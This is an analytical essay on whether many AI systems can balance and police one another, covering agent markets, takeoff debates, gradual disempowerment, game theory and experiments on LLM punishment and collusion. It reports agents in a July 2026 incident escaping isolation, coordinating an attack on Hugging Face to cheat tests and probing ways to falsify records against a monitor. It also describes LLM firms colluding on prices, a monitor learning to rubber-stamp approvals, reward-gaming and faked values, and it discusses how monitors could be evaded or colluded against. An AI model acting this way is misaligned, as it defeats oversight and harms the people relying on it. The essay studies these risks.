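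Experiments on self-evolving agents provide some evidence that mixing learning with doing can be profitable. In Das and colleagues' study, agents that learned while working completed more tasks than the same agents without learning, but also failed more safety tests. A company choosing between them would see the gain in completed tasks immediately, but might not discover the safety problems until something went wrong. These agents were far less capable than the ones Drexler had in mind, and they partly fit his description, because most of them learned by changing notes or tools while the underlying model stayed fixed.

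Drexler responds to competitive pressure by distinguishing tactics from strategy. In a battle or a financial market, a system that reacts in milliseconds will beat one that waits for a person, so people will hand over tactical decisions. Strategic decisions are slower and matter more, and people have time to compare advice from several systems before making them. This argument is reasonable for a decision such as whether to start a war, but it is less reassuring where strategy is mostly the sum of many small choices. A firm that lets its AI set every price and choose every supplier may also hand over its strategy without deciding to.

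### Markets for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) revive the idea of markets among programs and apply it to the AI agents that companies now sell. They expect these agents to trade with each other faster than people can follow. They call the result a "sandbox economy" and ask whether people will design it or it will develop unplanned, and how easily money and problems can pass between it and the human economy. They think the world is heading for an unplanned economy with few barriers between it and the human one.

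With an open border, a crash among the agents could empty people's bank accounts, while a closed border would contain the damage but leave the agents able to do little for anybody. The paper therefore considers designs in between, and one of its main tools is the auction. If two people's assistants want the same hour on a busy computer and bid with real money, the richer person's assistant can win every time. If each assistant instead starts with the same budget of a special currency, it has to decide which hours its owner needs most, and the two will tend to divide the computer according to need. The paper also proposes reliable ways to establish who an agent is and whom it works for, as well as "mission economies", in which markets reward agents for contributing to a shared goal.

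Even with equal budgets, a more capable assistant can predict its rival's bids and get more for the same money. If it can also improve itself, its advantage will grow.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by several of the same researchers, is closer to Drexler's view. It argues that general intelligence may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Testing each agent separately would then miss the danger, much as testing each worker would reveal little about what a company can do. The paper proposes making the market itself a safeguard, with reputations that agents can lose, records that auditors can inspect, and circuit breakers that halt trading when something looks wrong.

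Both papers propose designs but do not test them on working markets. Nobody yet knows whether a reputation system would restrain agents that can copy themselves and start again under a new name, or whether a circuit breaker would trip in time. Stock exchanges have used similar circuit breakers for decades, but not with traders that could quickly rewrite themselves.

### Does self-improvement stay in one place?

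A balance of power requires many systems of roughly comparable strength. It fails if one gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate all the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long 2008 argument between two bloggers, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, mainly about whether a system is likely to gain such an advantage.

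Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools good for improving one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about nearly everything, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community.

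Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop improved people's tools but left out the most important part, the brains using them. In his account, the same is true of nearly all history. Cats did not redesign the evolution that produced them, and inventing science left people with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that understood its own code could improve its own ability to make improvements, and he saw no reason to use past growth rates to predict what would happen then.

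Both men accepted a list of conditions, mostly Hanson's, that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. These are some of them:

| Condition | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Larger |
| Success depends on a few crucial choices | Larger |
| Valuable resources are cheap to seize and defend | Larger |
| Competitors can learn from each other's work | Smaller |
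| Competitors buy what they need from each other | Smaller |
| Each competitor can find its own niche | Smaller |

Yudkowsky added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He gave the most weight to this and the first row of the table, while Hanson thought information leaks had become more important over time. Hanson pointed out that the earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread to many peoples because outsiders could copy them.

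Their disagreement is mainly about how quickly one improvement leads to the next, compared with how quickly rivals can copy it. Suppose a system's first improvement takes 100 days and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before (80 days, then 64, and so on). Even an endless series would finish within 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 days. If rivals need 30 days to copy each step, they are at first never more than one step behind. But the seventh improvement takes only 26 days, so by then the leader is finishing steps faster than rivals can copy them. After the thirteenth, all the remaining steps together would take less than 30 days. No real system could keep this up forever, but one might get far enough ahead to upset the balance of power before it slowed down.

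If each improvement takes 20% longer than the last, because the easy ones come first, the leader slows down and the rivals stay close behind. Nobody in 2008 could measure which case applied, and Yudkowsky's evidence was indirect. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and are built in a similar way, yet humans can do far more. This suggested to him that a modest improvement in design can bring a huge gain in ability.

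He also gave what he called a "pretty naive" estimate of how quickly an AI would take off. On a scale that runs from the shortest meaningful time to the age of the universe, the range between a week and a century is narrow, so he reasoned that takeoff would probably take less than a week or more than a century. This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale, because research projects, budgets and the building of chip factories nearly all span between a week and a century.

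Hanson guessed that the world economy might come to double in a week to a month. He argued that growth this fast can still be shared if the systems involved buy parts, ideas and services from each other.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

Eighteen years later, the mutual improvement that Hanson imagined is under way, though at the scale of whole companies. METR attributed most of the 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic to AI. If one company moved 1.9 times as fast as an equal rival for a year, it would gain a lead of about eleven months at the rival's pace. If both sped up 1.9-fold, a lead that used to take six months to close would take about three, though the leader would also be advancing faster.

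METR's figure covers only one company, so it can't show which of these is happening. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI are pursuing the same kind of speed-up, which, according to Hanson's list, makes a runaway leader less likely.

Some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. If AI sped up part of the company's work 12 times and left the rest unchanged, that part would have to be about 52% of the work to make the whole 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI then did that part instantly, the whole would be only 2.1 times as fast as before, because people would still be doing the other 48% at the old pace. The calculation is rough, because the 12 comes from informal polls and the 1.9 measures how fast models improve, not hours saved. But it suggests that a large further acceleration would have to come from automating the work that AI cannot yet do.

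So far this looks more like Hanson's picture, with improvement spread across staff, suppliers and several competing firms. It does not refute Yudkowsky, who was describing a system that can redesign all of itself, which nobody has built. Secrecy also gives his view some support. Hanson relied on leaks to keep leads small, but companies that believe they have found a way to speed up their own research have a strong reason to prevent leaks, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence suggest.

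### A balance that leaves people out

Even if no system pulls ahead, people may not be among the powers that balance each other. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance in eastern Europe by dividing Poland among themselves until no Polish state remained.

Towards the end of the debate, Yudkowsky said he also feared a world of many AIs, because they would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". Unlike people, they could read each other's source code and watch all their investments at once. Hanson answered that economists understand quite well how selfish agents cooperate, and that a society of them would just spend somewhat more on policing. But he also suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove that they will keep a promise. That would make agreements among AIs far more reliable than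 any agreement between an AI and a person, who couldn't do the same.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose out without any conspiracy, because economies and states serve people partly out of need. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can also vote and choose what to buy, but those powers rest in part on society being unable to function without them, which will no longer be true as AI takes over their work.

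If a government collects 80 from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on machines, a strike by its citizens would take away most of its revenue, so it has good reason to listen to them. Suppose it later collects 5 from wages and 295 from machines. Its revenue has tripled, and a strike would now take away less than 2% of it. A government that wants to keep growing will then pay more attention to whoever runs the machines.

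Kulveit and colleagues think such changes would reinforce each other. Companies with more money can influence laws, new laws can speed up automation, and AI-written news and entertainment can make these changes seem normal. Each step might look sensible to the people who take it. Humanity could still permanently lose its influence, even if every AI did what its owner asked, obeyed the law, and stayed within Omohundro's size limit.

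Peterson and colleagues had seen part of this problem. They wrote that civilisation serves people only as long as people have something to offer in exchange, and that human skills will be worth little once machines are better at everything. They therefore want people to own capital, which should earn enormous returns in such a fast-growing economy. Taking capital from its present owners would provoke resistance, so they turn to "Inheritance Day", which Drexler proposed in 1986. Everyone alive on that day would receive an equal, tradeable share of all the unclaimed resources in space. This would happen only once, and parents would provide for later children out of their own shares. Because hardly anyone has experience managing so much wealth, Peterson and colleagues would release it gradually, as a trust does for a young heir.

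This would answer the worry about income if the owners could enforce their claims, but a person on Earth who owns an asteroid depends entirely on others to respect the title. It does less to answer the worry about influence. Suppose people own 10 units of wealth and AIs own 90. The AIs reinvest all their returns, so their wealth grows by 20% a year, while people spend half of theirs, so their wealth grows by 10%. After 20 years, people are almost seven times as rich as they were, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 10% to about 2%. Hanson, who compared people in this position to comfortable retirees, would not be much troubled by that. Kulveit and colleagues would be, because a group with 2% of the wealth and no role in production has few ways to protect itself if the others change the rules.

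Another reply is that societies already look after many people they don't need. Children and pensioners produce little, and most rich countries spend heavily on both. But the people who pay for this were once children, expect to grow old, and often love those they support. An AI may have none of these reasons to support people, unless its designers succeed in making it care about them.

People might also use AI to defend their own interests. An assistant that read every bill before parliament and explained who would gain from it could make voters better informed than they have ever been. This would help as long as votes still affected decisions and the assistants worked for their users more than for the companies that sold them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI in some areas, and strengthening the ways people can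 steer their institutions.

States that live on oil are a partial test of this argument. Many of them depend little on their citizens' work and pay little attention to their wishes, as the argument predicts. Norway is an exception. It has large oil revenues, but it saves them for later generations in a public fund, and voters can still remove the government. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil in 1969. If that is why it turned out differently, people's best chance to secure lasting voting and property rights is before the economy stops needing their work.

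## Whether AI systems can police one another

Omohundro expected ordinary people to be too weak to enforce voting and property rights, so he wanted other AIs to do it. In 2011, he called it a "conundrum" that people would probably need help from AI systems to make AI systems safe. He wanted the first systems, which would be provably limited, to help design a global "immune system" against accidents and malicious machines, and social contracts that would give AIs and people reasons to cooperate.

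### Who punishes the enforcers?

Omohundro wanted such contracts to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does best by following the rules as long as the others do. Driving on the right is an example, because anyone who drives on the left is likely to crash. A rule against theft is harder to sustain, because a thief gains unless somebody punishes the theft, and doing so usually leaves the punisher worse off.

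If one of ten AIs steals, any of the others could punish it but would lose 5 by doing so, so each would prefer that another AI do it. The group could punish any AI that lets a thief go, but then someone would have to punish the AIs that fail to do that, and so on without end.

A single rule can cover every level. Each AI trades only with AIs in good standing, and it loses its own standing if it steals or trades with one that has lost its standing. If an AI gives up 5 by refusing to trade with a thief, and good standing is worth 100 to it, it does best to refuse.

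Cutting off trade with a thief works only if the enforcers can identify the thief and agree on who it is. The loss of trade also has to hurt the thief, which it won't if the thief can make everything it needs. A thief can also bribe enforcers to keep quiet, so they need to be monitored too. If a thief offers an enforcer 30, and the enforcer would lose 100 if anyone found out, the enforcer has reason to refuse only if the chance of discovery is above 30%.

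Enforcers also have to keep up with the systems they police, so if those systems improve themselves, the enforcers will probably have to as well. They would then run the same risk of becoming less safe as they learn. If a monitor's owners rate it on how rarely it delays other systems, it could learn to approve everything, much as the customer service agent learned to hand out refunds.

### Cooperation with a known end

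When trading parties know which deal will be their last, cooperation can break down, starting with that deal and working backwards. Omohundro hoped to avoid this with a result by the mathematician Abraham Neyman. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that fully rational players can cooperate despite a known end if there is some limit, even a very large one, on the complexity of their strategies.

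He measured complexity by the size of the simplest machine that could carry out the strategy. As Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, a finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its next move, and its current state together with the other players' moves determines its next state. A machine with few states has little memory.

Suppose two AIs play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an AI earns:

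| | The other cooperates | The other betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **It betrays** | 4 | 1 |

Each AI cooperates until the other betrays it, and then betrays in every remaining round. This strategy needs only two states and earns each AI 300. An AI could earn 301 by betraying in round 100, when the other has no chance to respond. Betraying in round 99 would earn only 299, because the other would retaliate in the last round.

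An AI that betrays only in round 100 has to know when it has reached that round. The other AI makes the same move every time, so its moves don't show which round it is, and the first AI has to count. Counting to 100 takes 100 states. An AI with 99 or fewer can't do it, and does best by cooperating in every round.

If one AI enlarges its memory to 100 states, the outcome depends on the other's memory. If the other has at most 98 states, the two cooperate for 99 rounds. The larger AI then betrays in round 100 and earns 301, while the smaller one earns 297. The smaller AI would gain by betraying first in round 99, but it can't count that far, and betraying earlier gains it nothing. If the smaller AI has 99 states, however, it can betray in round 99. The larger one then has a reason to betray in round 98, and this simple form of cooperation breaks down.

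More complicated strategies can sustain cooperation even when both sides have enough memory to count the rounds. Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, implies that nearly full cooperation is possible in long games if the number of states on at least one side grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. One method is to begin with a long, intricate series of moves and treat any mistake as a betrayal. Remembering the series uses up the memory the AIs would need for counting.

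These theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't guarantee it, because two AIs that always betray each other also have no reason to change. Like the trading model, the theorems assume that payoffs stay fixed as the players grow more capable.

Efficiency could also weaken enforcement. In *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), the economist Ariel Rubinstein assumed that each player chooses a machine to play for it, wants the highest average payoff and, among machines with equal payoffs, prefers the one with the fewest states. He proved that cooperation then cannot be the outcome, even in a game that never ends. While both players cooperate, neither uses the state that punishes betrayal, so each can simplify its machine by deleting that state. The other player can then betray it without being punished. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their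 own inefficiencies, which in a peaceful society might seem to include the ability to punish.

### Hard problems as a defence for the weak

Another reason weak and strong AIs might coexist, according to Omohundro's *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), is that posing a problem can be much easier than solving it. A computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but recovering the primes from the product can take longer than anyone can wait.

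Suppose a weak AI protects its plans with a secret string of bits that an attacker can only guess. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so if the attacker becomes a million times faster, the defender can offset this by adding 20 bits (2²⁰ is just over a million). Omohundro imagined rivals making themselves so complicated that each wastes resources trying to understand the other. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought the waste would give them a reason to make peace.

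A similar asymmetry could help a weak enforcer, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A monitor might check a proof that a stronger system's new code will stay within its memory limit, even if the monitor could not have written the code. But many things people want to know, such as whether a plan is harmless, cannot be stated precisely enough to prove.

Omohundro's argument also assumes that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose answers are easy to check can't be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Also, if an AI can make itself unreadable to a conqueror, it can use the same ability to hide from the police.

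### When AIs can read each other's code

Openness can support cooperation too. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a "program equilibrium", in which players submit programs that can read each other before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 3 in the game above. A player who switches to a different program is betrayed and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even if they play only once and cannot retaliate later.

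Requiring identical programs is fragile, since one extra space would lead to betrayal. A more tolerant program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for an AI to trust a smarter successor, helps them here:

1. Let S be "both programs cooperate".
2. If there were a proof of S, each program could find it and learn that the other would cooperate. Both would then cooperate, so S would be true.
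3. The programs can follow this reasoning, so they can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, that is enough to prove S, and so they cooperate.

Today's language models can't police one another by inspecting each other's programs, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its billions of parameters. A self-improving system would also have to prove that it would run the program it disclosed and not rewrite it later.

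AIs can use the same methods to enforce agreements that work against people. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects "cooperate" by refusing to talk to the police. Suppose two AIs have the job of reporting each other's thefts, but they treat silence as cooperation and reporting as betrayal. The programs that could enforce a promise not to steal could equally enforce a promise not to report. AIs could also use the rule about good standing to punish informers, by refusing to trade with them. Making AIs' promises to each other more reliable therefore helps them both to restrain each other and to collude against the people they serve or are supposed to watch.

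### Would language models pay to punish?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would spend their own resources on enforcement. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and then chose how many tokens to put into its group's common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

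In one of the groups, members also received 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewards and punishments. A reward cost the giver one token and gave the recipient one. A punishment cost the giver one token and took three from the recipient. Agents could not talk to each other, and their names changed every round.

If all seven agents joined this group, contributed everything and punished nobody, each would end the round with 52 tokens. An agent that contributed nothing while the other six contributed everything would end with about 67. Six punishment tokens would be enough to cancel that gain, but each agent would do better if the others spent them, so enforcement creates a second dilemma.

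The researchers compared the models with people who had played a similar game in a 2006 experiment. Free riders here are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer:

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
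| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The bottom three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini often wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. However, o3-mini at a medium reasoning setting always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, though it contributed only about 11 tokens.

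The last column, which matters more for policing, shows that people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Llama's groups may have had little to punish, since nearly everyone contributed. That explanation works less well for GPT-4o, which gave about two thirds of its tokens and never punished anyone. Rewards can keep willing agents cooperating, but policing also has to deal with agents that would rather keep what they took.

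The evidence is thin. Most models had five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting had only one each. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier. The researchers also gave the agents no goal and no duty to enforce anything, so the experiment measured their inclinations rather than how well they would do the job if assigned it.

### Written rules and enforced rules

Another experiment compared telling agents not to collude with punishing them when they did. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round, a firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not communicate, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits.

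The study built on an earlier experiment with two firms, each of which could make a different one of two products for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete in both markets, each earns about 1,444 a round. If each sells only its cheaper product, each earns 1,800, and customers pay 70 a unit instead of about 63. The firms don't need to discuss this arrangement, because each can see from the sales figures that the other is staying out of its market.

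The researchers ran 90 games under each of three sets of rules. In the first, the agents only tried to make a profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, one program looked for signs of collusion in the public sales figures, and another imposed penalties from a published list. The penalties rose from a warning through fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit to a temporary ban from the market. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced their fines.

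| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models tested. It required 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and at least one firm received a penalty in 81 of the 90 games.

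At the prices in the earlier experiment, collusion earns a firm about 356 more per round. The smallest fine, 35% of profit, would be 630 on a profit of 1,800. Deterrence usually requires the expected fine to exceed the gain, so even this fine would make collusion unprofitable if the chance of receiving it were above about 56%.

The researchers measured collusion by much the same signs that triggered the enforced rules: firms specialising in one product and products with one dominant seller. Some agents may have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines could account for some of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

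The enforcer in this study was also an ordinary program with no language model. It had no profits to protect and could not accept a bribe. The study is therefore good evidence that penalties influence AI agents more than instructions do, but it provides little evidence about whether one AI would penalise another.

### The message board of July 2026

The largest known case of AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes happened in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to complete. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts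 AI models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the tests were scored so that they could cheat.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined in. METR describes one that identified the activity as malicious and took no part in it.

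The agents regulated each other for the benefit of their shared project. They assigned owners to tasks, asked each other to hold off on risky steps and gave one another time to object. After some confusion over names, a few began signing their messages cryptographically. METR noticed no free riding, and some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest. A group of agents can evidently solve the dilemma in the public goods game while working against the people in charge.

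The agents also expected an AI to read the records of their work and disqualify them if they had cheated, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. This expectation did not persuade them to stop. Many looked for ways to falsify the records, and about 7% of the records that METR examined contained small tests of a method for doing so. The simple deterrence condition leaves out the possibility that an offender who expects a monitor may attack it.

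The incident is weaker evidence about AIs whose job is to watch other AIs. Nobody had asked these agents to report misconduct or offered them anything for doing so. About 95% of those involved were copies of one experimental model, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. METR's figures also cover only agents that used the board, a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched. Still, the incident is consistent with the concern that copies of one model have little reason to report each other. It also suggests that individual agents' misgivings are a poor safeguard once a large group has started acting together.

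METR's methods provide more direct evidence about AI monitors. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were based on the same model. METR said it could not have done such an investigation in the time available without AI help. But the AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person would have avoided, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing.

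In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no sign that its analysts had lied, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

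### Making collusion harder

One remedy is to use monitors built on different models. If three monitors each miss 30% of violations and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of violations (0.3³). Three copies with the same blind spots will still miss 30%. Monitors from different companies will fall in between, since developers train their models on similar data and in similar ways.

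Using different models to check one another helps more with shared blind spots than with shared interests. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, pairs of firms run by models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs run by the same model, because dividing the market was profitable for both. In the July incident, too, two different models took part in the same attack.

Another approach is to separate detection from punishment. In the market experiment, one program detected violations and a second could impose only the penalties on a published list. Both left a record that nobody could alter. A monitor that can report an offence but cannot pardon it has less to offer an offender. Developers can also prevent a monitor from exchanging messages with an agent or meeting it repeatedly, since repeated dealings can sustain collusion. These measures depend on the barriers holding,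 and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but were not.

The third remedy is to reward agents that report. Competition authorities do something similar when they spare the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues, whose work Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues discuss, include leniency and whistleblowing among the human measures that might also apply to AIs.

Suppose ten AIs expect to gain 1,000 from a secret scheme, and anyone who reports it will receive 200. If the ten have separate goals and share the gain equally, each expects 100 from the scheme and does better by reporting it. Larger conspiracies are easier to break this way because each member's share is smaller. But if the ten are copies that want the same thing, each counts the whole 1,000 as a gain, so a reward of 200 won't tempt any of them. Rewards therefore work best when the monitors' goals differ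 from those of the systems they watch, which is a stronger requirement than using different models.

Rewards also give an AI a reason to invent offences. If a false report has a 10% chance of earning the reward of 200, it is worth 20 on average, so the penalty for an exposed lie has to be above about 22 to make lying unprofitable. Someone also has to be able to check the evidence, which is easier for a report of stolen money than for a claim that another AI is secretly planning something.

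It is unclear what would count as a reward for an agent that stops running when its test ends. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation*, asked for the name of the agent that had refused to join the attack, so that people could honour and remember it. This could not benefit the agent, because its run was over, but it might influence later models if they learn from what people write about the agent.

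## Learning human norms by taking part in society

Praise for an agent that has stopped running can matter only if other systems learn from it. Children learn many of their values this way, from what adults say about other people, and also by joining in and being corrected. Several researchers have proposed raising AI systems similarly, so that they acquire human values by living and working among people.

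Getting an AI to learn human norms is a different aim from deterring it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, use an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha is spending the night at a friend's home and picks some short stories to read in bed. Her friend's diaries are on the same shelf and would interest her far more, but she doesn't even consider reading them. She is unlikely to be caught, so fear of punishment doesn't explain her choice. If an AI could learn to behave like Martha, its good behaviour would not depend on society staying strong enough to punish it.

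### Are values easier to hold than to fake?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out the case for upbringing in an essay that IEET published. He considered a system that grows from below human intelligence to roughly the human level while people teach it. His "Value Learning Thesis" predicts that the system will very likely come to act on human values under two conditions:

- Its teachers are consistent and thorough, and they teach through real situations as well as in the abstract.
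- It has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what they ask.

The second condition matters to Goertzel because he thinks having values takes less work than faking them. Lies soon get complicated as they build on each other, and people who immerse themselves in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it.

Suppose that working out what a decent person would do takes 100 units of computing. A system that only pretends to be decent needs those 100 units plus another 80 to pursue its own plans and judge when nobody is watching. A system with 120 units therefore can't pretend, but if it rewrites its code to run twice as fast, it has the equivalent of 240 units, which is enough. The argument depends on the system having too little computing to pretend. Self-improvement can remove that limit, so the values would have to be firmly in place before then.

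A system might also learn something simpler than real or fake values, such as how to please its teachers. The customer service agent that handed out refunds had learned what earned high ratings, which is much easier than learning what customers are owed.

Goertzel drew on an argument by Richard Loosemore, who doubted that a highly intelligent AI would respond to "maximize human happiness" by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that a system that ignored so much evidence about what people meant would have failed far simpler requests long before, such as putting a red block on a green one. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to understand their instructions, but a weaker reason to expect them to care about following those instructions, since the chess machine can understand that its owner wants to turn it off and still resist.

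### Ethics as an attractor

Mark Waser made a bolder claim in 2008, quoted by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. By their account, Waser reasoned that cooperation and trade help with almost any goal, so intelligent agents will converge on them just as they converge on acquiring resources. If so, an AI's upbringing would have little effect on whether it becomes ethical.

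In their own model, though, an agent keeps cooperating only while it gains more from cooperation than from force. Stable cooperation develops only from certain starting conditions, and an AI far stronger than everyone else may start outside them. Even an AI that does cooperate because it benefits is more like the deterred agent than like Martha.

### Knowing a norm without following it

Leibo and colleagues recall that safety researchers in 2016 worried it would be hard to write common sense into a reward function, such as that a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. Today's language models can already distinguish the two cases because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

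But a language model can know a norm without being committed to it. Leibo and colleagues point out that a user can often tell a model to drop its values, and that a one-line prompt can make it act like a righteous person or a psychopath. They think this would be harder to do if the model knew more about its situation, such as who is using it and for what. That knowledge would help the model resist a user who misleads it, but it wouldn't stop a system that has its own reasons for ignoring the norm.

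Human psychopaths can also know norms without caring about them, though they grow up in the same society as everyone else. Living among others is evidently not enough unless something in the learner makes it care about other people. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered human-like designs and systems that learn values the most promising long-term approaches. A human-like design might include this capacity to care, but its designers would have to know which part of the human mind to copy.

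### How disapproval keeps norms stable

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give a detailed account of how a newcomer could learn norms by taking part. They model people as choosing what to do much as a language model chooses its next words, by continuing a pattern from their memories and the present situation. Their theory uses three terms:

- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent.
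- A sanction is anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval.
- A norm is a behaviour that people across a society, including strangers, conventionally encourage, or whose opposite they discourage.

A sanction in this sense differs from a fine because it can work without costing its target anything. If someone tells her friends that the president behaved appallingly, the president may never hear of it, but the friends learn how a president ought to behave. An agent is sensitive to sanctions if a memory of disapproval makes it less likely to do the same thing:

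p(action | situation, memory with disapproval) < p(action | situation, memory without it).

For example, an assistant might answer a funeral notice with a joke 20% of the time, but only 5% of the time after seeing people object to somebody else's joke.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that societies tend to keep their norms and that newcomers tend to adopt them. Each act of disapproval discourages the behaviour and sets a precedent for disapproving of it next time. But newcomers must be able to recognise disapproval. When the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, she misunderstood repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to make their disapproval steadily plainer. The conjecture also depends on newcomers continuing patterns much as everyone else does. A language model trained on human writing may do this, but perhaps less so after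 it has rewritten itself many times.

The theory allows for people having different values. Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts between people who will never agree. They doubt that there are values everyone would agree on if they knew more and thought for longer, which some alignment researchers have hoped to find. They would therefore like to see many AI systems, each learning from the community that uses it. For example, swearing could be acceptable for a comedy writers' assistant but not for a kindergarten's.

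Learning norms this way would avoid imposing one group's values on everybody, but it helps less when a community's norms are terrible. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that an extremist network could customise a chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They see no single answer to when the company behind the underlying model should step in.

### Conventions among language models

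AI systems might also learn norms from one another. In 2023, Liu and colleagues trained language models on simulated social interaction. Simulated agents can give feedback indefinitely, but they can pass on only the norms that their designers and underlying models already have.

Agent societies have since become much larger. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists a 2023 virtual town of 25 agents, a 2024 project with about 1,000, and Moltbook, a social network of about 2.6 million AI agents.

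Groups of language models can develop conventions of their own, and a committed minority can overturn them, according to a 2025 study by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. A simple model, separate from their experiment, shows how a minority might do it. In a large population, each agent copies the majority of its last three partners. Everyone says "red" except a few who always say "blue":

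| Agents committed to "blue" | Share of all agents who end up saying "blue" |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 17% |
| 12% | 100% |

In the model, a committed minority can overturn a convention once it reaches about 11% of the population. That threshold would be different if the agents remembered more partners, but the model shows how a convention can look stable until the minority grows slightly larger. An AI that can copy itself could easily create such a minority. Adding 15 committed copies to a society of 100 would make them 13% of the population.

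People can deliberately teach bad behavior to an AI that learns from them. In 2016, a coordinated group of users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive remarks. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system should assess whether its teachers are trustworthy and that developers should test new norms before the system acts on them.

### What happened on Moltbook

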